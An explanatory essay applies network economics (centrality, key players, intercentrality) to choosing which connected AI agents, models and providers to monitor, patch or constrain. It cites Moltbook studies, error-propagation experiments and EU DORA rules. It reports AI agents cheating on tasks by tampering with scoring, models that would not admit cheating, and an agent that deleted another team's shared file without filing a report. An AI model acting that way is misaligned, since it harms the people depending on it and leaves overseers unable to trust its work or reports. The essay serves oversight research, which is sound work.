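# Where to spend a limited oversight budget across connected AI systems

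## What an oversight budget buys when AI systems are connected

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan its own steps and acts through other software. Organisations now run many agents together, and one agent's output becomes another's instructions or evidence, so an error in one place can cause damage in another. The people responsible, whether a company's security team or a regulator, can rarely examine every agent, tool and supplier involved, so they have to choose which to examine. Network economics has a developed theory of how to make that choice. Most of the theory was developed for crime, markets and information campaigns, and the few direct tests on AI systems have been small.

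Governments already treat the spread of failures between connected systems as a separate hazard. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber agencies from five countries warn that a single error could set off failures across a whole group of agents and tools. In one of their scenarios, other agents have come to trust the outputs of a purchasing agent. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the purchasing agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and then alters contracts and approves payments while the logs look legitimate. An auditor who ranked components by their individual risk would have checked that tool last.

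### Five agents and one check

Suppose a firm runs five agents. Agent A looks up facts and passes them to B, C, D and E, each of which answers a different group of customers. On its own, each agent would cause one unit of harm a week. Half of the harm from A also occurs at each of the other four. The firm has the budget to check one agent, and a check removes the harm that originates with that agent.

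Without a check, A has 1 unit of recorded harm and the other four systems have 1.5 each, for a total of 7. Checking B removes the 1 unit that originates in B and leaves 6. Checking A removes A's own unit and the half-unit it passes to each of the other four, and leaves 4. An overseer who went by incident counts would never pick A, because it has the lowest recorded harm of the five.

If B handles twice as many customers as before and causes 2 units of harm by itself, it is both the riskiest and the busiest agent. Checking B would save 2 units, while checking A would still save 3. B is the better choice only when the harm it causes by itself exceeds 3 units.

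Real agent groups show the same imbalance. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted an error in two popular frameworks for running agents, LangGraph and CrewAI, both arranged as a hub with workers around it. An error that started at the hub reached every agent, while one that started at a worker reached 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compared a factual error in the input shared by all the agents with an error given to a single agent. Across six workflows, the shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and the single-agent error lowered it by about 2 to 4.

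Where a failure appears is also a poor guide to where it began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) covers 95 failed runs, in which a median of five recorded steps separated a fault's origin from its symptom. Commonly, a mistaken belief led to a message to another agent, and then to an action. Yu and colleagues tested ways of choosing which agent to repair. They disabled the functions of selected agents in six workflows, then let each repair policy restore the original instructions of at most one agent. Their own policy took each agent's decline in performance, subtracted the part that upstream agents could explain, and repaired the agent with the largest remainder. Accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.31, compared with 0.32 for the undamaged workflows, and the policy beat repairing a random agent, the last agent or the agent whose behaviour had changed most. The faults were artificial and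 the model was small, so the result is better evidence for repairing faults at their origin than for how much accuracy would improve elsewhere.

### What the money buys

From here on, a *system* is any unit an overseer can deal with separately, such as an agent, a model, a server that offers tools to agents, or a provider. A *link* is a connection through which one system's behaviour can change another's. The *map* is the overseer's record of systems and links, and it may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. *Own risk* is the harm a system would cause if it had no links to others. *Spillover strength*, written β, is how much of a change in one system passes along a link to the next. In the firm above, every system started with an own risk of 1, and β was 0.5.

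An overseer can spend money on a system in three ways. *Monitoring* means inspecting what the system does. *Patching* means lowering the system's own risk, for instance by correcting its instructions or replacing a faulty component. *Constraining* means removing the system, or limiting what it may do or whom it may reach. Monitoring reduces harm only when someone acts on a finding or the monitor blocks a bad output before it spreads. Constraining works immediately but reduces service. Shutting down agent A would cut the firm's total harm to 4, as patching it would, but would leave B, C, D and E with no facts to work from.

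A limited oversight budget has to cover both auditors' time and computing, because the monitor is often itself a language model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) attributes the monitor's cost mainly to the text it reads and writes, at prices that differ about tenfold between cheap and expensive models. The cost of reading grows in proportion to the length of the record if the monitor reads each message once, but roughly with the square of that length if it rereads the whole record at every step.

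False alarms take up reviewers' time and interrupt service. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares an audit of every action with an audit of only those actions that trip a filter. The full audit caught 81.5% of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. The selective audit caught 72.8%, wrongly flagged 5.9%, and used 69% less text. The test set had only 68 safe runs, so the full audit raised eight false alarms and the selective audit raised four. If the same rates held in a business with 10,000 harmless runs a day, the full audit would halt about 1,180 of them and the selective audit about 590. A person would have to clear each halted run or leave a customer waiting.

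### Writing the network down

A map becomes usable for calculation as a table of numbers, a matrix called G. The entry G_ij is the effect of system j on system i, so each row belongs to the system that feels an effect and each column to the system that causes it. Take a retriever that passes documents to an analyst, which passes conclusions to a writer:

| Effect on: | of the retriever | of the analyst | of the writer |
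|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Writer | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An entry of 1 marks a full-strength link, and fractions can mark weaker ones. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the two-step routes. Here G² has one nonzero entry, for the route from the retriever to the writer, and G³ is all zeros because no route has three steps.

Write b for the list of own risks and h for the list of resulting harms. Each system's harm is its own risk plus whatever arrives from the systems that feed it:

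h = b + βGh

Solving for h gives

h = (I − βG)⁻¹b

where I is the identity matrix, with ones down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse looks opaque, but it is shorthand for a sum over routes, b + βGb + β²G²b + …, in which own risk comes first, then harm that has travelled one link, then two, each further link shrinking the contribution by another factor of β. With every own risk at 1 and β at 0.5, the retriever's harm is 1, the analyst's is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the writer's is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75.

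Adding up a system's column of the inverse gives its *reach*, the total harm across the network that one unit of own risk at that system produces. Adding up its row gives its *exposure*, the harm that arrives at the system when every system has one unit of own risk. The retriever has a reach of 1.75 and an exposure of 1, while the writer has a reach of 1 and an exposure of 1.75. A patch reduces total harm by the system's reach times the own risk that the patch removes. If all three systems have one unit of own risk, completely patching the retriever therefore prevents the most harm, 1.75 units. If the analyst's own risk were 20% higher, completely patching the analyst would prevent more, 1.8 units.

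The equation comes from the theory of games on networks. In *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006) used it to find the *key player*, the member whose removal lowers total activity the most. They identified this player with a score they named *intercentrality*. The survey *Key Players* covers later tests in fields from criminal networks to microfinance. In *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020) asked how a planner should divide a budget across many players at once.

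The sum over routes is always finite in a network without loops, because every route ends. Yu and colleagues point out that their model of a finite workflow therefore needs no stability condition. With loops, the sum may not be finite. If the writer's drafts go back to the retriever as search material, the three systems form a ring. Each system's harm then rises to 2 at β = 0.5 and to 10 at β = 0.9, where the writer's harm in the open chain would be only 2.71. At β = 1, the harm grows without limit.

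For any network, the sum stays finite for every pattern of own risk when the *spectral radius* of βG is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues, and it measures how much a disturbance grows or shrinks per step once it has circulated for a while. Ballester and colleagues proved the condition for two-way links and noted that it also applies to one-way links. A cruder check is often enough, since the condition holds if every row of βG adds up to less than 1. Someone has to check, because software will usually invert the matrix even when the condition fails. For the ring at β = 1.5, it returns a harm of −2 at every system.

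### What the centrality scores count

Network analysis tools offer several scores for how central a node is, and an overseer may be tempted to use the most convenient one. *Centrality Measures in Networks* (Bloch, Jackson and Tebaldi, 2016) showed that the standard scores all combine information in the same additive way and differ only in which information they use.

*Degree* counts a node's direct links, with separate counts for incoming and outgoing links when links are one-way. *Betweenness* counts how often a node lies on the shortest routes between other nodes. *Eigenvector centrality* makes each node's score proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores, so a few links to central nodes can outweigh many links to marginal ones. *Bonacich centrality* counts all routes from a node, including those that revisit a node, and discounts longer routes. When links are symmetric and the discount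 is β, Bonacich centrality equals both reach and exposure.

For the open chain at β = 0.5 the scores disagree about whom to check:

| System | Direct links | Betweenness | Reach | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 1 | 0 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Analyst | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Writer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.75 |

The analyst is the busiest system by either of the first two counts, but the retriever still does more harm per unit of its own risk. Eigenvector centrality can't rank the systems here because the network has no loop, so every score is zero. It works better where influence circulates. Bloch and colleagues describe a related score that counts routes only up to a chosen length. When that length is one step, the score ranks nodes as degree does. As the length grows without limit, the score approaches Bonacich centrality if spillovers are weak enough for the sum to converge, and eigenvector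 centrality if they are not.

Ballester and colleagues define Bonacich centrality by summing along rows, which works when links are symmetric. But if links run one way and G_ij is the effect of j on i, the row sum measures how exposed a system is to the others. An overseer who applies the formula unchanged to such a network of AI systems will rank them by how much harm they receive instead of how much they cause.

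### Spillover that someone chooses and spillover that just happens

In the economists' models, h is a list of actions. Galeotti and colleagues give each player a private return b_i on effort, add β times the neighbours' efforts to that return, and subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the player's effort. The player's best effort is then b_i plus β times the neighbours' efforts, weighted by G, which matches the harm equation term by term. Actions are *complements* when β is positive, so more activity by one player raises the neighbours' activity, as when one gang member's crimes make another's more profitable. They are *substitutes* when β is negative, as when a resident clears less snow because the neighbours have cleared some.

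Engineers use the same algebra for power grids and water supplies, where there are no players. *Inoperability* is the percentage by which an infrastructure fails to work. In the model that *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) sets out, each infrastructure's inoperability at the next moment is a weighted sum of the others' current inoperability, plus any outside damage. Inoperability settles at the level given by the same inverse as before. According to *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022), Haimes and Jiang developed that model in 2001 from Wassily Leontief's analysis of how industries depend on one another. *Systemic risk and network intervention* (Damonte, Como and Fagnani, 2019) notes that the formula can describe either the equilibrium of a game or the resting point of a process. Yu and colleagues fitted a closely related model to agents built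 on language models. They measured how errors in each agent's input led to errors in its output, then chained the measurements together.

The results from Yu and colleagues give some idea of how far to trust the mechanical reading for AI. The chained model ranked test conditions by the strength of the final error with an average rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a regression that went straight from the first error to the last. Its typical error in predicting the size of the effect was only slightly smaller than the regression's, at 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26. They also deny that their linear model makes text generation linear. On this evidence, the equation is better at ranking conditions than at predicting how much harm will occur.

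In a game, the solution includes everyone's response to the planner, since each player chooses again after b changes. The mechanical reading drops the players and so leaves out these responses. It uses a β that someone measured while the systems behaved as usual, and the algebra does not account for a developer who moves risky work to wherever the auditors are not looking.

The planner could also take its objective from the players' payoffs, but an overseer of faults has to choose one, and the choice affects where protection should go. Damonte and colleagues studied a hub with many leaves, where an adversary chooses which nodes suffer the largest random shocks. Over a wide range of budgets, a planner who wants to steady the network's average should put all the protection on the hub, because shocks at the leaves partly cancel out. A planner with the same budget who wants to limit the swings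 at each node should protect the leaves as well.

Faults also have a maximum size, which a linear equation does not capture. *Local Weak Limits for Equilibrium and Risk in Economic Networks* (Amini and Wu, 2026) covers network games, production networks and payments between banks with one general recursion, but the payments need a cap because no bank pays more than it owes. Error is also capped for an agent that either believes a falsehood or does not. In the model of Xie and colleagues, a small error grows at first if β times the spectral radius of the network exceeds the rate at which agents correct themselves, then levels off as fewer unconvinced agents remain.

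Because of the ceiling, a repair can reduce harm by much less than the linear equation implies. For hub-shaped groups, Xie and colleagues estimated a 67% chance that an agent holding the error passes it along a given link in a given round. An agent with four neighbours that hold the error then has a 98.8% chance of picking it up in that round. Repairing one of the four lowers that chance only to 96.4%, whereas under the linear equation it would remove a quarter of the incoming harm.

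## Drawing the map of systems and links

To use the harm equation, an overseer needs a list of systems, a strength for each link between them, and an own risk for each system. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the unit, meaning the smallest thing that someone can inspect, repair or shut off separately.
2. List all such units, including those that never appear in a log.
3. List the links by type: messages and delegated tasks, shared tools and data stores, a shared underlying model, a shared provider.
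4. Give each link a direction and a strength.
5. Give each system an own risk.

Contracts, configuration files and access records are usually enough for the first three steps. Strengths and own risks need experiments.

### Choosing the unit and listing the systems

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows how much a map can change with the unit it counts. The platform claimed 1.5 million agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found roughly 17,000 human accounts behind them, or 88 agents per account. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these people control their agents through text files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If one person writes the files for 88 agents, an overseer may do better to treat the person as the unit, because one correction at that level can change all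 88 agents.

The grouping also depends on which identifier the overseer can see. *MoltGraph* (2026) grouped Moltbook agents by the X username attached to them. One username had 2,328 agents, and no other had more than four. That username belonged to the platform's creator, who had made many agents for maintenance and testing.

The choice is easier inside a company because the overseer knows who can change what. If two agents share the same instructions, nobody can repair one without the other, so they can go on the map as one system. A tool that an engineer can disconnect while the agent keeps running should appear separately.

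Activity logs are a poor place to start the list because they omit inactive systems. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented on Moltbook, while the platform reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups. In a company, the equivalent is a backup agent or forgotten tool server that still holds working passwords. Lists of credentials, invoices and contracts will turn up more of these than message logs. A published model's page on Hugging Face, a large public repository, has a field for the base model it was built from. Developers fill in this field themselves, so a blank does not prove that the model was not built from another.

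### Links and their directions

| Type of link | What can travel along it | Direction | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and delegated tasks | False facts, bad instructions | Sender to receiver | Message logs, workflow code |
| Shared tools and data stores | Altered, deleted or planted records | Writer to store, store to readers | Access permissions |
| Shared model | Flaws that every copy has | Model to each user | Configuration files |
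| Shared provider | Outages, breaches, policy changes | Provider to each customer | Contracts, invoices |

A delegated task needs two links on the map, because the agent that assigns the work can pass on a bad instruction and the agent that does it can send back a bad answer.

Shared stores are easy to miss because the systems involved may never exchange a message. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A map based on messages would show no link between that agent and the other team.

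An overseer who borrows someone else's map can misread the direction of its links. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) draws each arrow from the agent that comments to the agent that receives the comment. This is a sensible way to record attention, but harm would often travel the other way, because the commenter has taken in the other agent's post. If the agent that wrote the post then reads the comment, that is a second link. Anyone who took the arrows for the path of harm would rank the most active commenters as its greatest sources. In the data from *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), the most active commenter posted 166,624 comments and received 3,021.

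Drawing a separate map for each kind of harm helps because a single strength rating for each link can't describe both outages and false information. A provider's outage stops every customer at once without spreading false facts, while an agent may pass on a false fact and cause no outage.

### Why a shared model is a system of its own

Suppose four agents run on the same model and exchange nothing with each other, and a flaw in the model causes one unit of harm a week at each agent. If the map includes the model and its link to each agent, the overseer can see that repairing the model would prevent four units of harm a week. The total should count only the harm at the agents, because a model harms nobody until something uses it. If the map leaves out the model, the overseer sees only that the four agents tend to fail on the same inputs, and may draw links between them to explain the pattern.

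Those links lead to bad decisions. If the overseer links each of four agents to the other three with β at 0.2, each agent's reach is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Patching a fault in one agent alone, such as a bad line in its instructions, then appears to prevent 2.5 units of harm for each unit of own risk, when it really prevents one. With six agents, each row of βG adds up to 1 and the calculated harm grows without limit, even though nothing passes between the agents. The overseer also still can't select the model, where the flaw is.

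Price and colleagues saw the same growth in links with forums instead of models. They needed only 12,039 links to record which of 10,191 agents had posted in which of 759 topic forums. When they instead linked every two agents that had posted in the same forum, they got about 32 million links, mostly because of one general forum that most agents used. To limit its effect, they divided the weight of each shared forum by the number of other agents posting there. That is reasonable for studying agents alone, but an overseer looking for a common cause should keep the forum, or the model, as a system with one link to each of its users.

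The same goes for providers, shared instruction templates, and a base model that developers have used to make others. The links run one way, from the shared thing to its users, unless there is a route back, as when a developer trains the model on its users' outputs.

### Why a logged contact is not yet a spillover

Counting messages in the log would be the quickest way to fill in the matrix. Moltbook is a good test of that shortcut because researchers have measured both who contacted whom and whether the contact changed anything.

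Hou and Ji found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, but this doesn't show that those agents steer the rest. In *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) collected 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments, calculated eigenvector centrality, and found a few agents with high scores and a great many near zero. These scores only describe the pattern of connections, so they can't show that anything spread, although the researchers took them to suggest that a small elite drives the spread of information and trends on the platform.

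Li and colleagues tested for influence directly. When an agent commented on a post, they measured how close in meaning that post was to about 20 of the agent's own posts from before the comment and about 20 from after. If the post had influenced the agent, the later posts should have been closer to it. Instead, the changes centred on zero and looked much like those for randomly chosen posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. Votes had no visible effect either. Agents did not move towards the kinds of posts that had earned them approval any more than they appeared to when the researchers shuffled the scores.

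In the same study, Li and colleagues looked for lasting hubs by calculating each account's daily PageRank, a score that rises when an account receives attention from others that themselves receive attention. Only a handful of accounts stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day, so an audit list based on one day's hubs would soon have been out of date. The share of attention held by the top accounts also fell sharply after the first few days, which may be why Hou and Ji, who collected the posts available on 2 February, found attention so concentrated. Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen drew comments, and only one drew valid recommendations.

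A null result about topics doesn't rule out some kinds of harm, because an agent could follow a malicious link or send money and keep writing about the same topics. The test also needs agents with a long posting history, which most lacked. Price and colleagues put the median account's observed lifespan at 2.48 minutes.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) instead looked for the spread of particular texts. The study started with 1.4 million Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026, dropped about half as spam for one crypto token, and used keywords to find some 2,000 posts that might contain self-spreading messages. It then searched for other posts with the same links, unusual names or ten-word sequences. One account or a few had written most or all of the posts in each resulting cluster, though the clusters looked at first like contagion. When those accounts stopped posting, new posts soon stopped too. *Mind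 Viruses* describes the analysis as rough, and such a search would miss an idea that agents restated in their own words.

*MoltGraph* has the main evidence on the other side. It separates accounts that post a lot from accounts whose posts set off responses. For each of three accounts in a forum named crab-rave, other agents commented later on the same post in 97.32% of cases, with average delays of about 26 to 146 minutes. The study treats this as agents triggering one another, but the follow-up rate alone can't establish that. Busy posts attract further comments anyway, and the three accounts' identical rates may mean they commented on much the same posts. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) similarly warns that the reply links in its own data show association but not cause.

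### Who was posting

All of these results depend on who wrote the posts. The main studies cover different parts of the platform's first weeks and handle that question differently. The earliest is *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026).

| Study | Window in 2026 | Data | Position on who was posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days, to 31 January | 6,159 agents, 115,031 comments | Cannot verify that autonomous agents wrote it all |
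| Hou and Ji | All posts available on 2 February | 17,417 agents, 161,320 links | Treat it as a mixed human and AI system |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | 15,083 accounts, 192,410 comments | Make no claim, because account checks were weak |
| Li and colleagues | Launch to 8 February | 290,251 posts, 1.84 million comments | Assume that every participant is an agent |
| Li, on posting rhythms | 14 days | 55,932 agents, 447,043 comments | Estimates the human share |

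The study of posting rhythms relies on how OpenClaw, the software behind most Moltbook agents, schedules activity. It typically wakes an agent every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean, counting a result below 0.5 as autonomous and above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check on the method, because every agent needed new credentials afterward. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. But the percentages are rough, because promotional wording and the characteristics of the owner's account did not match the timing results at all,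 and unreliable hosting could also make an agent's posts irregular.

Li also found that four accounts, coordinated to within a second, produced 32% of all comments. After the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) counted 6,384 posts by a single account in 15 days but did not check whether the accounts it studied were non-human.

On the map, a person who runs several agents is a common cause, just as a shared model is. The agents' posts can resemble each other, or appear seconds apart, without any agent affecting another. Human involvement also weakens the null result from Li and colleagues. If people were prompting many of the agents, the agents' lack of response to each other may partly reflect what those people wanted to post about.

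The map also depends on which comments are counted. Holtz found that about 20% of reply links ran both ways, and Price and colleagues found about 1%. Holtz included replies to comments, while Price and colleagues had only comments made directly on posts. They could also collect at most 100 comments per post, compared with 1,000 for Holtz. Such caps mainly remove links from the busiest posts, and so from the accounts an overseer would be looking for.

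### Measuring a link with a marked error

Instead of guessing how strongly two systems are linked, an overseer can put a harmless, recognisable error into one system's output and count how often it turns up downstream. Yu and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues, ran versions of this experiment on groups of agents. A good planted error would almost never appear by chance and gives nobody anything to act on, such as opening hours for a warehouse that does not exist.

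Suppose an overseer runs a test copy of the chain from retriever to analyst to writer 100 times with the marker in the retriever's output and 100 times without it. A search of the analyst's output finds the marker in 30 of the marked runs and falsely detects it in 2 of the unmarked runs. The estimated strength of the link from retriever to analyst is therefore 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.19 to 0.37. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many runs. The estimate is the product of β and the link's entry in G. If this is the strongest link on the map, the overseer can set β to 0.28, enter this link as 1, and enter a link of strength 0.14 as 0.5.

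The overseer needs only one series of runs per source, because each run lets them look for the marker at every other system. For 20 systems, 100 runs each plus 100 shared clean runs comes to 2,100 runs. Whether such detail is worth that many runs is a separate question, as is what to do when the systems have changed since the test.

A count taken several steps downstream includes indirect routes, whereas G should contain only direct ones. With a strength of 0.5 per link, a marker from the retriever reaches the writer a quarter of the time, entirely by way of the analyst. If the overseer enters that quarter as a direct link from retriever to writer, the equation counts it twice. There are two ways round this. The overseer can test one system at a time, planting the marker in its input and reading only its output. Or, having planted markers everywhere, the overseer can arrange the total effects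 in a matrix T, with ones down the diagonal, and recover the direct links from

βG = I − T⁻¹

For the chain, T has 0.5 for each neighbouring pair and 0.25 from retriever to writer. The formula returns 0.5 for the two real links and 0 for the false one. With real counts, sampling error will leave small nonzero entries where no link exists. The formula also assumes, as the equation does, that effects add up.

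The marker should resemble the faults that the overseer cares about, because an agent may copy a reference number without question yet correct an implausible price. The method of searching for the marker has to suit the systems. On Moltbook, Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates and close rewordings were rare, so searching for exact strings would catch most copying there. For an analyst agent that summarises its sources, the overseer needs to search by meaning and have a person check a sample of the matches. After each run, someone has to clear the marker from memories and data stores, or it will still be there when the next run starts.

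Other types of link need other tests. An overseer can rerun the same tasks on a different model and see which failures disappear, since it can't plant an error inside a provider's model. To test dependence on a provider, it can cut off access to that provider in a test environment and record what stops working.

### Putting a number on own risk

Systems can differ far more in their own risk than in their reach. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scoring. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports the highest rate, 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because rates vary this much among Google's models,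 knowing the developer is a poor substitute for testing the model.

In the firm with five agents, agent A had a reach of 3 and agent B a reach of 1. Suppose A ran on the model that cheats in 0.8% of runs and B on the one that cheats in 62.8%, and each agent's own risk was proportional to its cheating rate. Repairing B would then save about 26 times as much harm as repairing A, despite A's greater reach. Workload can reverse the order again. If A ran 10,000 times a day and B ran 100 times, A would cheat 80 times a day and B about 63. An estimate of own risk therefore needs the failure rate, the number of runs and the harm per failure, but public test scores provide only the failure rate.

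Even the failure rate depends on the setup as much as on the model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Stricter instructions cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under them. The measured rate also depends on how cheating is counted. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under the basic instructions, whereas an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found it in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. Asking models whether they cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

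Public scores are good enough for a first ranking. The overseer should then retest the systems near the top with the instructions, tools and tasks that the business uses. If the map lists the model as its own system, the overseer should record the model's failure rate there and include in each agent's risk only what that agent's instructions and tools add. Otherwise the overseer would count the same cheating twice.

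### A map that EU law requires

Financial firms in the European Union already have to keep part of such a map. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. The register lists the provider, the service and the business function that depends on it, and for critical functions it also covers important subcontractors. National supervisors pass the registers to the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets), which use them to designate critical providers for direct EU oversight.

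DORA sets four criteria for designation, and three of them resemble centrality measures:

| DORA criterion | Nearest network measure |
|---|---|
| How widely a failure would disrupt financial services, given the number of firms that rely on the provider and their assets | Degree, weighted by the size of the firms |
| The importance of those firms, and how far others depend on them | Eigenvector centrality |
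| Reliance on the provider for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors | Reach |
| How hard the provider is to replace | None |

The resemblance is loose, because DORA does not combine the criteria into one score or discount longer routes. One criterion also covers how easily a provider can be replaced, which centrality leaves out. Deleting a provider from a matrix removes its links and changes nothing else, but real customers would look for another supplier. None of the four criteria covers how likely the provider is to fail, so designation is closer to a ranking by reach than to one by reach times the provider's own risk.

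The authorities published the first designations on 18 November 2025, naming 19 providers. The list includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom and the data-centre company Equinix, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that reaches a model through one of the listed clouds has a contract with the cloud company, so the model's developer appears in the register only if the bank records it as a subcontractor. Two banks could therefore depend on the same model through different clouds without the register showing it. A bank that runs a freely published model on its own machines may have no contract to register.

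## Finding the system whose removal helps most

Patching a system stops only the harm that starts there, whereas removing it also stops harm that started elsewhere and would have passed through it. In the chain from retriever to analyst to writer, with every own risk at 1 and β at 0.5, the retriever was the best system to patch, preventing 1.75 of the 4.25 units of harm. But the analyst is the best system to remove. Removing it prevents 2.25 units, because the retriever and the writer are left with 1 unit each, while removing either of the other two prevents 1.75.

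With three systems, an overseer can delete each one in turn and add up what is left. Ballester and colleagues found a formula that scores every possible removal from a single calculation on the original network. They derived it from a model of people who choose how active to be.

### The model behind the score

Each player i chooses an effort x_i, which can't be negative. In its simplest form, the player's payoff is

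u_i = x_i − ½x_i² + β Σ_j G_ij x_i x_j

The three terms are the return on effort, a deduction that grows with effort, and a bonus that depends on the neighbours' efforts. In *Who's Who in Crime Networks. Wanted the Key Player* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2004), the bonus arises because criminals learn from their associates how to avoid arrest, so a person whose associates are more criminally active runs less risk in each crime.

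A player who takes the others' efforts as given does best where a little more effort would add nothing to the payoff. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best response:

x_i = 1 + β Σ_j G_ij x_j

In equilibrium, every player makes a best response, so x = **1** + βGx, where **1** is a list of ones. This is the harm equation with every own risk set to 1. Its solution is x = (I − βG)⁻¹**1**, so each player's effort equals that player's Bonacich centrality. Players respond only to their direct neighbours, but those neighbours respond to theirs, so effort depends on every route through the network.

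The full model adds competition, because criminals may be after the same loot, and what one takes is no longer there for the others. If γ is the strength of competition and T is the sum of all the centralities, each player's effort is their centrality divided by 1 + γT, rather than the centrality itself. Total effort is then T/(1 + γT), which still rises whenever T does, so the best removal at any level of competition is the one that lowers T the most. An overseer concerned with faults can usually set γ to zero.

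The game has exactly one equilibrium if β times the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1. This means that the penalty for effort rises fast enough to outweigh the encouragement players give each other. When links are symmetric, this condition is the same as the one on the spectral radius. An overseer needs to check it only once, because removing a player never raises the largest eigenvalue.

### Scoring a removal

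Removing a player reduces total activity in two ways. The direct effect is the loss of that player's own effort. The indirect effect is that the remaining players, including those who never dealt with the removed one, lose a source of encouragement and cut back too. In a network of AI systems, the direct effect is the harm that no longer occurs at the removed system, and the indirect effect is the harm that no longer reaches other systems through it.

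Intercentrality adds the two effects together. For symmetric links and equal own risks, it is

c_i = B_i² / m_ii

where B_i is the Bonacich centrality of system i, and m_ii is the entry for i on the diagonal of (I − βG)⁻¹. That entry counts the routes from i back to itself, with longer routes discounted. It includes the route of zero steps, so it is always at least 1.

*Structural Interventions in Networks* (Sun, Zhao and Zhou, 2021) gives a short way to see why the formula works. Suppose that, instead of removing system i, someone lowers i's own risk until the harm at i is zero. System i then passes nothing on, so harm at every other system is the same as if i were gone. One unit of own risk at i adds m_ii units to the harm at i, because some of it circulates and returns. Bringing the harm from B_i to zero therefore takes a cut of B_i/m_ii. Each unit of the cut lowers total harm by the reach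 of i, which also equals B_i when links are symmetric. Multiplying the cut by the reach gives the formula, B_i²/m_ii.

The cut is usually larger than the system's own risk, so no real patch could achieve it. If the system has no incoming links, the cut equals its own risk, which is why shutting down agent A in the five-agent firm prevented the same 3 units as patching it.

### A router between two teams

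Ballester and colleagues illustrate the score with 11 players, who can stand for AI agents. One agent routes work between two teams of five. Within each team, every agent exchanges messages with every other. Two agents in each team, the gateways, also exchange messages with the router, while the other three communicate only within their team. Every agent's own risk is 1.

| Agent | Links | Centrality, β = 0.1 | Intercentrality, β = 0.1 | Centrality, β = 0.2 | Intercentrality, β = 0.2 |
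|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 4 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | **41.67** |
| Each gateway | 5 | 1.88 | **3.28** | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| Each inner agent | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

The key player is a gateway at β = 0.1 and the router at β = 0.2, although a gateway still has higher centrality in the second case and therefore more harm recorded against it.

The totals confirm the scores. At β = 0.2, the centralities add up to 91.67. Removing the router lowers the total to 50.00, because the network splits into two separate teams in which each agent has four links and a harm of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Removing one gateway lowers the total to 51.33. The direct effect is larger for a gateway, whose own harm is 9.17 compared with 8.33 for the router, but this difference is outweighed by the router's larger indirect effect, 33.33 compared with 31.17.

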